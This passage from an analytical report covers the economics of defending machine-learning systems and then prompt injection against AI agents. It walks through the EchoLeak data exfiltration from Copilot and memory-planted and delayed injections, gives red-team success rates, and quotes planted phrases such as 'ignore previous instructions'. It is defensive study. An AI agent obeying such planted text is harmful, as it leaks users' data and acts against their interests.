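Herley's figures also depend on who pays for fraud. American banks were absorbing almost all of it, and victims' remaining losses were small because federal rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days. Nobody can refund a patient for a leaked diagnosis, and a ten-hour delay in treating a cancer that a model missed is not comparable to ten hours on the phone to a bank.

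### Can liability and fines correct the incentive?

Legal theorists have long held that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it, as Anderson and Moore note. If the identity checker had to compensate the banks and their customers in full, the $25,000 defence would save it $30,000 a year, so it would buy the defence.

However, compensation works only if the victims can show what happened and the firm can pay. If the identity checker had only $5 million, it could not lose more than that. The defence would then save the firm at most $5,000 a year, so the firm would again decline the defence.

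A fine that applies only after a successful attack has the same weakness. The defence lowers the annual probability of an attack by one in 1,000 and saves the firm $1,000 of its own losses, so the fine would have to be $24 million to supply the other $24,000 of incentive. If an inspector instead had a 10% chance each year of discovering that the firm lacked the defence, a fine of $240,000 would be enough. Rules that apply before an attack can therefore work with much smaller penalties, but somebody has to decide in advance which defences a firm needs.

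### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU sets rules in advance for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned components from outside the developer, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

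The measures must also suit the circumstances and the risks. This seems to let a provider reject robust training and rely on access controls, monitoring and human review, if it can explain why they are enough. A provider that has never considered the attacks would find that hard to explain. The article thus penalises having no plan more clearly than having a non-robust model, which matches the distinction Raff and colleagues draw between security and robustness.

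The wording also leaves a lot undecided. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compared the article with machine learning research and found shortcomings and legal difficulties that they hope technical standards will address. The EU has postponed the duties partly because those standards are not ready, and the delay gives its standards committee time to describe how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026). According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

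For now, Article 15 does not require a European lender to protect its credit model against poisoning, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The delay is a weak reason to ignore poisoning, because a model designed today may still be in use in December 2027, and it is usually cheaper to record where training data came from while collecting it than to work it out later. Many systems, such as film recommendation services, fall outside the Act's high-risk category and will not have to meet Article 15 even then. For film recommendations this seems reasonable, because an attack would do little harm.

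### What insurance adds

Insurance pays for a firm's losses, but it doesn't by itself give the firm a reason to prevent other people's. It can improve security if insurers charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Over time, insurers could also collect the data on attacks that individual firms lack. But a policy may exclude losses caused by AI, leaving the firm or its customers to bear them, so a firm should check the wording before relying on it.

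Insurance may not help much even when it pays out. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers, using published data on ransoms and recovery costs. Each company chose the spending that was best for itself. Requiring every company to buy insurance hardly changed outcomes, but requiring every company to spend at least 2% of its resources on security in each round left the companies better off than when each made its own best choice.

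The second result is surprising, because a company that already makes the best choice should not benefit from a restriction on that choice. Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute it to a lack of coordination. No company takes into account that its weak security helps to keep attacks profitable, but a rule that applies to every company makes them less profitable.

In the simulation, spending the typical 1% of resources stops 28% of attacks, and spending 2% stops about half. We can't apply the 2% figure to machine learning because nobody has comparable figures for defences against attacks on models. A uniform minimum would also make firms with harmless sales-forecasting models pay for protection they don't need. Still, the simulation shows that each firm's choice can be rational even when all of them would be better off under a rule.

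### The case for waiting

Even a firm that would bear the whole loss may have a good reason to put off buying a defence. Gordon (2007) pointed out in testimony to the US Congress, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, that nobody can observe the losses a defence has prevented, so its benefits are hard to estimate. A firm can respond by waiting. If it can invest later, it has what economists call a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest. This option is worth more when the firm is less certain about the benefits and can't get its money back once it has invested.

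*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) repeats and extends an example that Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn gave in 2003. A company can hire security consultants for $1 million, and the fee is the same whether they start now or next month. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. Hiring them now prevents an average of $120,000 a month for 12 months, or $1.44 million, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If the company waits a month, it will hire them only if the losses turn out to be high. It would then save $200,000 a month for 11 months, or $2.2 million, which leaves $1.2 million after the fee. Since the chance of this is 50%, waiting is worth $600,000 on average, $160,000 more than hiring the consultants now.

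The advantage depends on how much the company could lose in the first month. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that, during this month, attackers steal data worth $10 million that the consultants would have protected. This adds an expected loss of $200,000, so the company should hire the consultants immediately.

Information from other firms can also make waiting less attractive. In the extended example, the company joins a group whose members report their attacks to each other, and can then predict with 85% accuracy whether its losses will be high. If it predicts high losses, it should hire the consultants at once. Otherwise, it should wait. This raises its expected saving from $600,000 to $646,000. But members of such groups are often tempted to learn from others without reporting their own attacks, and few firms have anything to report about attacks on models.

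### Letting the attacker find the weakest link

A firm can also learn which defence to buy by waiting. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this as an "iterated weakest link". A firm protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks, each of which would cost it $25,000. The attacker knows how hard each attack is and uses the easiest one that the firm hasn't blocked, if it is profitable. The firm has only a rough idea of which attacks are easiest, but it can block the route an attacker has used.

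The table shows the best strategy for a firm that has to buy all its defences at the start, and for one that can add more later.

| Firm's uncertainty | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences bought at first | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
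| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, the firm that can wait suffers more attacks but wastes less money on unnecessary defences. Its return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the firm that has only one chance. A successful attack therefore does not always mean that somebody made a mistake.

In the model, even a very uncertain firm should start with three defences rather than none. When uncertainty is high, being able to add defences later makes it worthwhile to buy seven at the start, but a firm with only one chance to buy them gives up because it doesn't know where to spend the money.

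British banks had this problem when they introduced PINs for card payments. They correctly predicted that fraud with lost and stolen cards would fall in Britain, but didn't foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to payments made without the card. A firm protecting a model has at least as much trouble predicting what attackers will try. If it spends its whole budget on robust training, it may block an attack nobody was going to use.

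Böhme and Moore assume that each attack costs the firm only 2.5% of the asset's value, and that the firm learns what to fix from each attack. They also leave out the costs to everybody else, and say that governments may therefore have to intervene even when waiting is best for the firm.

### How large can the first loss be?

A simple calculation shows when those assumptions matter. Suppose a defence costs $200,000 a year and would stop an attack completely, and there is a 10% chance that attacks start this year. If L is the firm's loss before it can respond, waiting costs 0.1 × L on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if

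0.1 × L < $200,000, or L < $2 million.

If the firm also has to pay the full $200,000 as soon as attacks start, the limit is $1.8 million. We can estimate L by multiplying the daily loss by the number of days the firm needs to notice and stop the attack, then adding any damage that stopping it won't repair. The table gives this estimate for four invented cases.

| Attack | Daily loss | Days to notice and stop | Lasting damage | L | Cheaper choice |
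|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a fraud detector, noticed quickly | $20,000 | 14 | None | $280,000 | Wait |
| The same evasion, noticed late | $20,000 | 120 | None | $2.4 million | Buy now |
| Leak of 100,000 medical records | None | 1 | $5 million | $5 million | Buy now |
| Backdoor in a model | $10,000 | 60 | $1.5 million to investigate and replace the model | $2.1 million | Buy now |

A firm can reasonably wait to defend against many kinds of evasion, because the losses often start small and the firm can stop them. For example, a phishing detector that misses a brand's old logo can catch it once somebody adds the logo to the reference list. But a firm can't make medical records private again after strangers have copied them. It can replace a poisoned model, but only after finding out that the model is the problem, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years.

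The firm also has to be able to notice an attack. The two evasion cases in the table differ only in how long this takes, and that changes the best choice. A firm that doesn't monitor its model for attacks can't justify waiting to buy defences, because it won't know when to stop waiting. It should therefore buy monitoring at the start, though it can put off more expensive defences.

The two problems with a firm's calculation can also combine. If customers bear three-quarters of the loss, the firm's own share reaches $2 million only when the total reaches $8 million. The firm would then benefit from waiting even when a first attack would do $7 million of damage.

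After a major breach in 2013, the American retailer Target said it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology, according to *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. The company had already identified the defence, so the breach mostly affected when it would pay for it. The breach alone doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, because that depends on what the company knew beforehand.

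### What a quiet record can hide

A firm that has never noticed an attack may underestimate its expected loss, because a costly attack can be too rare to appear in its records. Suppose a lender loses $100,000 a year to small frauds and also faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost $50 million. Its expected loss is $600,000 a year. There is about a 90% chance that a decade of records will contain only the small frauds, in which case a lender relying on those records will underestimate its expected loss by a factor of six.

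Ten years without an attack are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any annual probability of attack up to about 26%. This range assumes the risk has stayed the same for ten years, which is unlikely if the lender has replaced its model or opened it to more users. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI systems are changing so quickly that the frequency and severity of past incidents are not enough to predict future harm, so they rely partly on the judgement of 272 experts. That is reasonable when there is so little data, but the experts don't have a long record of attacks to learn from either.

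A firm that considers only expected loss will also treat a 1% annual chance of losing $50 million as equivalent to losing $500,000 every year. If the lender has $20 million in reserves, it can survive the yearly losses for a long time, but the $50 million loss would bankrupt it. Gordon therefore told Congress that firms should also consider how much their possible losses vary. The lender's owners may still worry too little, because they can lose only the $20 million, and creditors and customers would bear the other $30 million.

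### Many firms, one model

Rare losses are even harder to estimate when many firms depend on the same model. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. Each controls how it uses the model, but neither trained it. Attackers who find a way to fool the model may be able to use that method against both.

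Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. In one case, each firm has its own model with its own flaws. In the other, all of them use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw and uses it against every firm.

| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without victims | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
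| Chance of ten years without victims | Practically zero | About 90% |
| Victims in the worst plausible year | About 20 | 1,000 |

Each firm's expected loss is the same in both cases, but a firm can learn the risk by asking other firms only when their models are separate. A survey of all 1,000 firms would then find about ten attacks a year, and every firm could estimate the rate fairly well. If the firms all shared one model, the survey would most likely find no attacks for a decade, and 1,000 records without an attack would be no more informative than one.

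Sharing a model also makes insurance difficult. If each attack costs $1 million, an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms needs about $10,000 a year from each to pay the average claims. With separate models, the insurer pays out roughly $10 million in most years, about as much as it collects. With one shared model, it usually pays nothing but occasionally owes $1 billion, a hundred years of premiums. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers therefore charge more for risks that many of their customers share. Anderson and Moore also doubt that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made software companies liable for flaws in their products. A supplier whose model thousands of firms use might have the same difficulty.

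Firms that share a model might also leave it to each other to look for flaws. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and a thorough test costs $50,000 and reduces each firm's expected loss by $1,000. The test would reduce their combined expected loss by $1 million, but no single firm has a reason to pay for it. The supplier is the obvious one to run the test, but it may not do so either if it isn't liable and customers can't tell a tested model from an untested one.

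Yet a shared model may be safer than 1,000 separate ones. A large supplier can hire specialists whom few of its customers could afford, see attacks on all those customers, and fix a flaw for everyone at once, as Google did with Gmail. In the example, the shared model is no safer than the separate ones. If it halved the probability of an attack, the average number of victims would fall to five a year, though the worst year would be just as bad. Real firms also share less than the firms in the example, because they connect the same model to different data and add different checks, so a trick that gets a fake receipt past the retailer may not work against the hospital.

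### Limiting the worst case

The possibility of a rare disaster can't justify every defence. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that attacks on AI deserve proactive measures even though they are rare, because they could do great damage. But anybody can justify a large budget by imagining a large enough loss. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and no firm could check whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

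A firm can often learn more by calculating how much damage its system could do before anybody intervened. Suppose a lender's model can approve up to 50 loans a day of up to $20,000 each, and staff review the approvals at the end of each five-day working week. Somebody who completely controlled the model's answers could take at most $5 million before the review. If staff instead review each day's loans before the money goes out that evening, the lender loses almost nothing to any fraud they recognise. If they can only review the loans after the money has gone out, a daily review still cuts the maximum loss to $1 million, provided they notice the fraud. The lender can calculate these limits without any history of attacks, and they hold whether the flaw is in its own model or in one that it shares with 1,000 other firms.

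## What changes when a model reads untrusted text and can act?

The lender in the last example can calculate its worst loss because its model only approves or refuses loans. An AI agent may be able to search files, run code, send email and make payments, so an attacker who hijacks it can do many kinds of damage. Hijacking an agent can also be easier than the attacks in earlier sections, because the attacker only has to write something the agent will read.

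### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. If an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the sequence contains the developer's rules, the employee's request and the text of every message. Labels mark where each part begins, but they are only conventions, as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). Developers can train a model to rank their own rules above a user's request, and the request above text from outside, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow that ranking.

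To test this, Serpa and colleagues gave models a secret code with orders never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into giving up the code. Of 363 models, 296 revealed it at least once. The researchers discarded another 17 and had not finished with the remaining 50, so they did not show that any model was resistant. The secret was a random string and the attacker was the user, so the results are weak evidence of how often a planted email would work, but they do show that models can be talked into breaking a developer's rules.

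Older software had a similar weakness. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this works because database languages have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. Models also learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

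A filter can't reliably pick out malicious sentences either, because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is just part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

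### From an email to a leak

In an indirect attack, somebody plants a message where an agent will find it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared file. The agent reads the message while doing something else for its user, treats it as an instruction, and carries it out with the user's permissions.

EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this can lead to a data leak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they have access to. The attack had four steps:

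1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email sound as if they are for the employee and never mention AI, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. The email covers many topics, so that a search is likely to return it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot's search returns the email along with internal documents, and all of it goes into the model's input.
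3. The model follows the email's instructions. It takes the most sensitive information in its input and adds it to the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the information out. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, passed the request on to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Copilot opened only files the employee was allowed to see, so ordinary access controls had nothing to block.

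There is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it in June 2025, and said no customers were affected. Microsoft ran both the email service and Copilot, so it could look for signs of an attack more easily than most victims, but it also had an interest in reporting none.

Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on other products. In one example listed by Serpa and colleagues, a message in a public Slack channel made Slack's assistant leak data from private channels. In another example they list, a bug report on GitHub made a developer's assistant publish private data.

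The planted instruction doesn't have to take effect immediately. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice containing an instruction to forward it to the attacker only if the user asks to pay it, so testing the agent with a request for a summary would not reveal the attack. Another kind of attack saves a rule in the agent's long-term memory. An agent that retrieves the rule in a later session may treat it as trusted guidance, even though it came from a stranger's document. An attacker can also split the instructions between two web pages so that neither looks dangerous alone.

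### Both parts of the expected loss can grow

An agent can increase both the probability of a successful attack and its cost.

The probability of an attack rises because so many people can send input to the model. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send input to an agent that reads the employee's email. An attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, and can send the same email to thousands of people.

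Even rare attacks with a low success rate can then add up. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 emails from outside every day. If one in 100,000 contains an attack and 2% of the attacks work, the company suffers about seven successful attacks a year.

The cost depends mostly on what the agent can do. If it can only show the user a summary, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also pay one invoice of up to $1,000 without approval, those seven attacks could cost about $7,000 a year. With the same model and attackers but a limit of $50,000, they could cost $350,000.

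Businesses as well as criminals plant prompts for AI agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026). The company had used the prompts as a measure against abuse. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents.

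### AI also lowers the attacker's costs

Several practitioners in the earlier surveys thought that nobody would bother to attack them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a reason to expect this to become less true. They describe the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack.

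Developing an attack used to take a lot of skilled work, so criminals either put great effort into one rich target or used the same crude attack on millions of people. Language models can do much of that work cheaply, which makes smaller targets worthwhile. Suppose a flaw in an obscure program would let a criminal steal $20 from each of 1,000 people. The criminal would lose $30,000 if finding the flaw took $50,000 worth of human labour, but would make $18,000 if a model found it for $2,000.

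AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware normally locks every victim's files and demands payment, but some victims have backups and others would pay far more to keep a secret. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find such secrets in half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found evidence of an executive's affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

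Carlini and colleagues also compared language models with a conventional tool for finding sensitive data. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with less than 5% false alarms. The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. That was a big increase in 2025, but still less than a dollar per employee. They expected prices to keep falling, and noted that one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

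Most of this applies to any computer crime. Criminals can use AI against a firm that uses none, so easier attacks are not a reason to protect models in particular. But they do weaken the argument that a firm is too small or obscure to attack. If a model can tailor a planted email to each company's software and staff, targeting one more company takes little extra work.

Defenders can raise attackers' costs again. Townsend (2026), in *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports on a technique that uses deceptive prompts to lure attackers' AI agents towards decoys and dead ends. In tests, it reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and made each success 23 times as expensive. If the same factor applied to the $2,000 flaw above, the attack would cost $46,000 and no longer be profitable. But attackers will presumably learn to recognise the decoys.

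### What red teams find

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. One model that could process images usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture.

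Another operation combined several weaknesses. The testers used prompts in a less common language to discover which internal functions a product had. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. This supports the argument in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" that attackers look for the easiest way through a whole system.

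The team also found that larger models in one family were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to manipulate. A large model might also understand malicious instructions in an encoding that a smaller model can't read. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe selected cases and don't say what share of the products they broke into, so their paper is better evidence of how attacks work than of how many products are vulnerable.

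*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

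System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, now sometimes show how the success of attacks depends on the number of attempts. When the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark was run on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, 4.7% of single attempts worked, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

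If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate within n attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, which is 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Repetition helps the attacker, but less than this calculation suggests, probably because some test scenarios are much harder than others. An attacker who fails repeatedly is likely to have picked a hard one. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 10% of the time in the other half. The overall rate is then 5% for one attempt, 33% within ten and 50% within 100, which is fairly close to the real pattern.

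The table shows some later figures for Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Mythos Preview figures from a summary of that model's system card, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
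| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browsing in Anthropic's own software | Not given | 0% of 129 scenarios |

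The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one test, but most attacks succeeded against it in another, which shows how much the setting matters. A firm that chooses a model for its score in coding tests learns little about how safely the model can operate a screen.

Still, the models and their safeguards have improved. Attacks on Opus 4.8, the version before Opus 5, had a success rate of 5.5% in the Gray Swan general test. Anthropic also tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. These attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

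Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule from the section on recorded attacks, and that bound assumes the scenarios were a random sample of real use. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and that one target was Anthropic's browser extension. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

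### Why a test doesn't give the rate of attack

All these figures answer the question of how often an attack works if somebody tries it. The number of successful attacks a firm suffers also depends on how many people try:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate.

Suppose that in testing, 5% of attacks succeed against one firm's agent and 0.5% succeed against another's. If the first agent faces one real attack a year and the second faces one every day, the first firm can expect a successful attack about once in 20 years, while the second can expect nearly two a year despite its agent's lower failure rate. A red team can't measure how often real attackers will try, because its members attack when somebody pays them to or offers a prize.

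The test result may also differ from the success rate of real attacks. Red teamers often see how the agent responded and can adjust their next attempt. A criminal who plants an instruction in an email may hear nothing if it fails, and can't tell whether a filter caught it or the user never asked a relevant question. But the criminal can email 10,000 people and needs only one success.

Large tests can also cover less than they seem to. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that the many attacks a red team finds may be the same attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by properties such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it changes the agent's memory. Of the possible pairs of properties, 13% appeared in none of the nine. When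 the researchers varied 40 existing cases, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

### Defences for agents

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions or use a second model to detect them. These measures stop many ordinary attacks but have often failed against attackers who know about them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve published defences. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original tests, but in the study, attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

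Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, therefore assume that somebody will fool the model. Their main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The simplest way to limit a model's permissions is to let it choose only from a fixed list of actions and never show it the results. A customer-service agent, for example, might be able to send customers a link to their last order or to the password-change page. The model never reads the order record, so nothing planted there can affect what the agent does, but the agent also can't answer questions about what the record contains.

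A more flexible agent can read the results of its actions but has to decide on its steps before it reads them. If an employee asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

**Separating untrusted data.** The model that can use tools never reads outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. Suppose the agent needs to reply to an address in a document. The second model finds the address, and an ordinary program stores it under a label. The first model addresses a message to that label, and the program fills in the address without showing it to the model. An instruction hidden in the document never reaches the model that can act, though the document's author can still supply a false address.

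CaMeL, a system that extends this idea, has a model write a small program for each task and tracks where every piece of data came from. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which roughly triples the cost of running the model.

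A later comparison found a much larger loss of usefulness. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested 13 existing defences and their own on several benchmarks. On AgentDojo with no attacks, the agent completed 86.0% of tasks without a defence and 42.5% with CaMeL. This test and the earlier one used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

The next table gives Du and colleagues' results on two harder benchmarks. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and AgentDyn contains tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Tool Filter lets the agent use only the tools it selects at the start, and Progent checks each action against a list of rules. "Tasks completed" is the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

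| Defence | DTap: attacks that succeeded | DTap: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

On AgentDyn, three of the defences stopped almost every attack, but mainly because they stopped the agent from doing almost any useful work.

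RATION does better because it sets limits for each task instead of fixing the plan in advance. Some limits come from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend. Others come from records of similar tasks, so if an agent makes far more changes than usual, the system prompts it to reconsider. This can catch attacks in which no single step breaks a rule, such as repeatedly restarting a service until nobody can use it.

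The researchers designed the winning system, and some of them work at Perplexity, an AI company, so independent tests would be useful. They did try attacks tuned to RATION, which raised the attack success rate in one field of work from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions brought the rate down to 1.2%.

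In an independent test, Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written specifically to get around it did no better. But the test used a small model and only one such attack, written by hand, so a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

We can roughly estimate what the lost usefulness costs. Suppose each completed task is worth $2 and one task in 10,000 contains an attack. Going by the DTap figures, Tool Filter costs about $1.03 per task in lost work and lowers the attack success rate by 27.5 percentage points, so it saves money only if a successful attack costs more than about $37,600. RATION costs less than a cent per task in lost work and saves money if a successful attack costs more than about $270. The measured loss for RATION is well within the margin of error, and the calculation ignores running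 costs. Even Tool Filter might be worth using for an agent that can leak a customer database, but not for one that only sorts newsletters.

The agent can also ask the user to confirm before it does anything risky. This keeps most of its abilities, but takes the user's time and attention. Suppose an employee approves 50 actions a day and one in 100,000 is malicious. The employee would see a malicious one about once in eight years, and would probably have stopped reading the requests long before then. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

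Even a careful user may not know enough to refuse a harmful action. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs built an add-on that seemed to offer a random fact every day. The add-on later changed its own description to tell the agent how to use a separate WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker in what looked like an ordinary message. Asking the user to confirm works best for rare actions whose consequences are easy to see, such as a large payment to a new recipient.

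### Is this just ordinary security?

A sceptic can argue that EchoLeak does not prove researchers right to worry about adversarial examples, because the useful defences are ordinary security design. Narisetty and colleagues trace these defences to principles from the 1970s, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs and checking every action against a fixed policy. None of them requires a robust model. EchoLeak's email was readable prose, so a model trained to resist tiny changes to an image or a sentence would have had no particular protection against it.

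Unlike an altered image, a planted email has no original it must resemble and no fixed right answer, because whether the agent should follow the email depends on what the user wanted.

The sceptic is largely right about what firms should buy, but the earlier research produced a lesson that applies to agents. For years, researchers published defences that worked against known attacks but failed against attacks designed to break them. The twelve defences against prompt injection failed in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that adversarial examples remain unsolved after more than a decade, and give this as a reason to secure the system around the model, since the model itself may stay vulnerable.

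Even ordinary remedies can make an agent less useful. Websites lost almost no usefulness when they stopped text typed into a form from running as a database command, since no visitor needed to type commands there. But people buy agents to read messages and work out what to do about them, and the strictest defences take away much of that ability.

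## How often are AI agents attacked?

Red teams can measure how often an attack on an agent works, but not how often anybody tries one. In 2026 two groups looked for attempts by searching the public web for planted instructions. Their results can be used to estimate a rough base rate for web pages, but not for email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

### Planted instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers added about 3,300 matching pages from two search engines that scan internet servers directly. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so they grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. That left 15,387 planted instructions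 on 11,722 pages.

The table shows the main purposes of the instructions. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 6,987 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 1,460 |
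| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 141 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

About 80% of the instructions came from the websites' operators, and only 1.4% from comments and other user posts. The most common wording tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues count this as an attack, but an operator who wants to stop AI companies from copying the site might call it self-defence.

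Attempts at sabotage or theft were rare and often crude. One was an instruction to delete a database table called "users", which could work only if the model had access to a database with a table of that name. In 48 cases, people had the more modest aim of getting hiring software to favour a particular job candidate.

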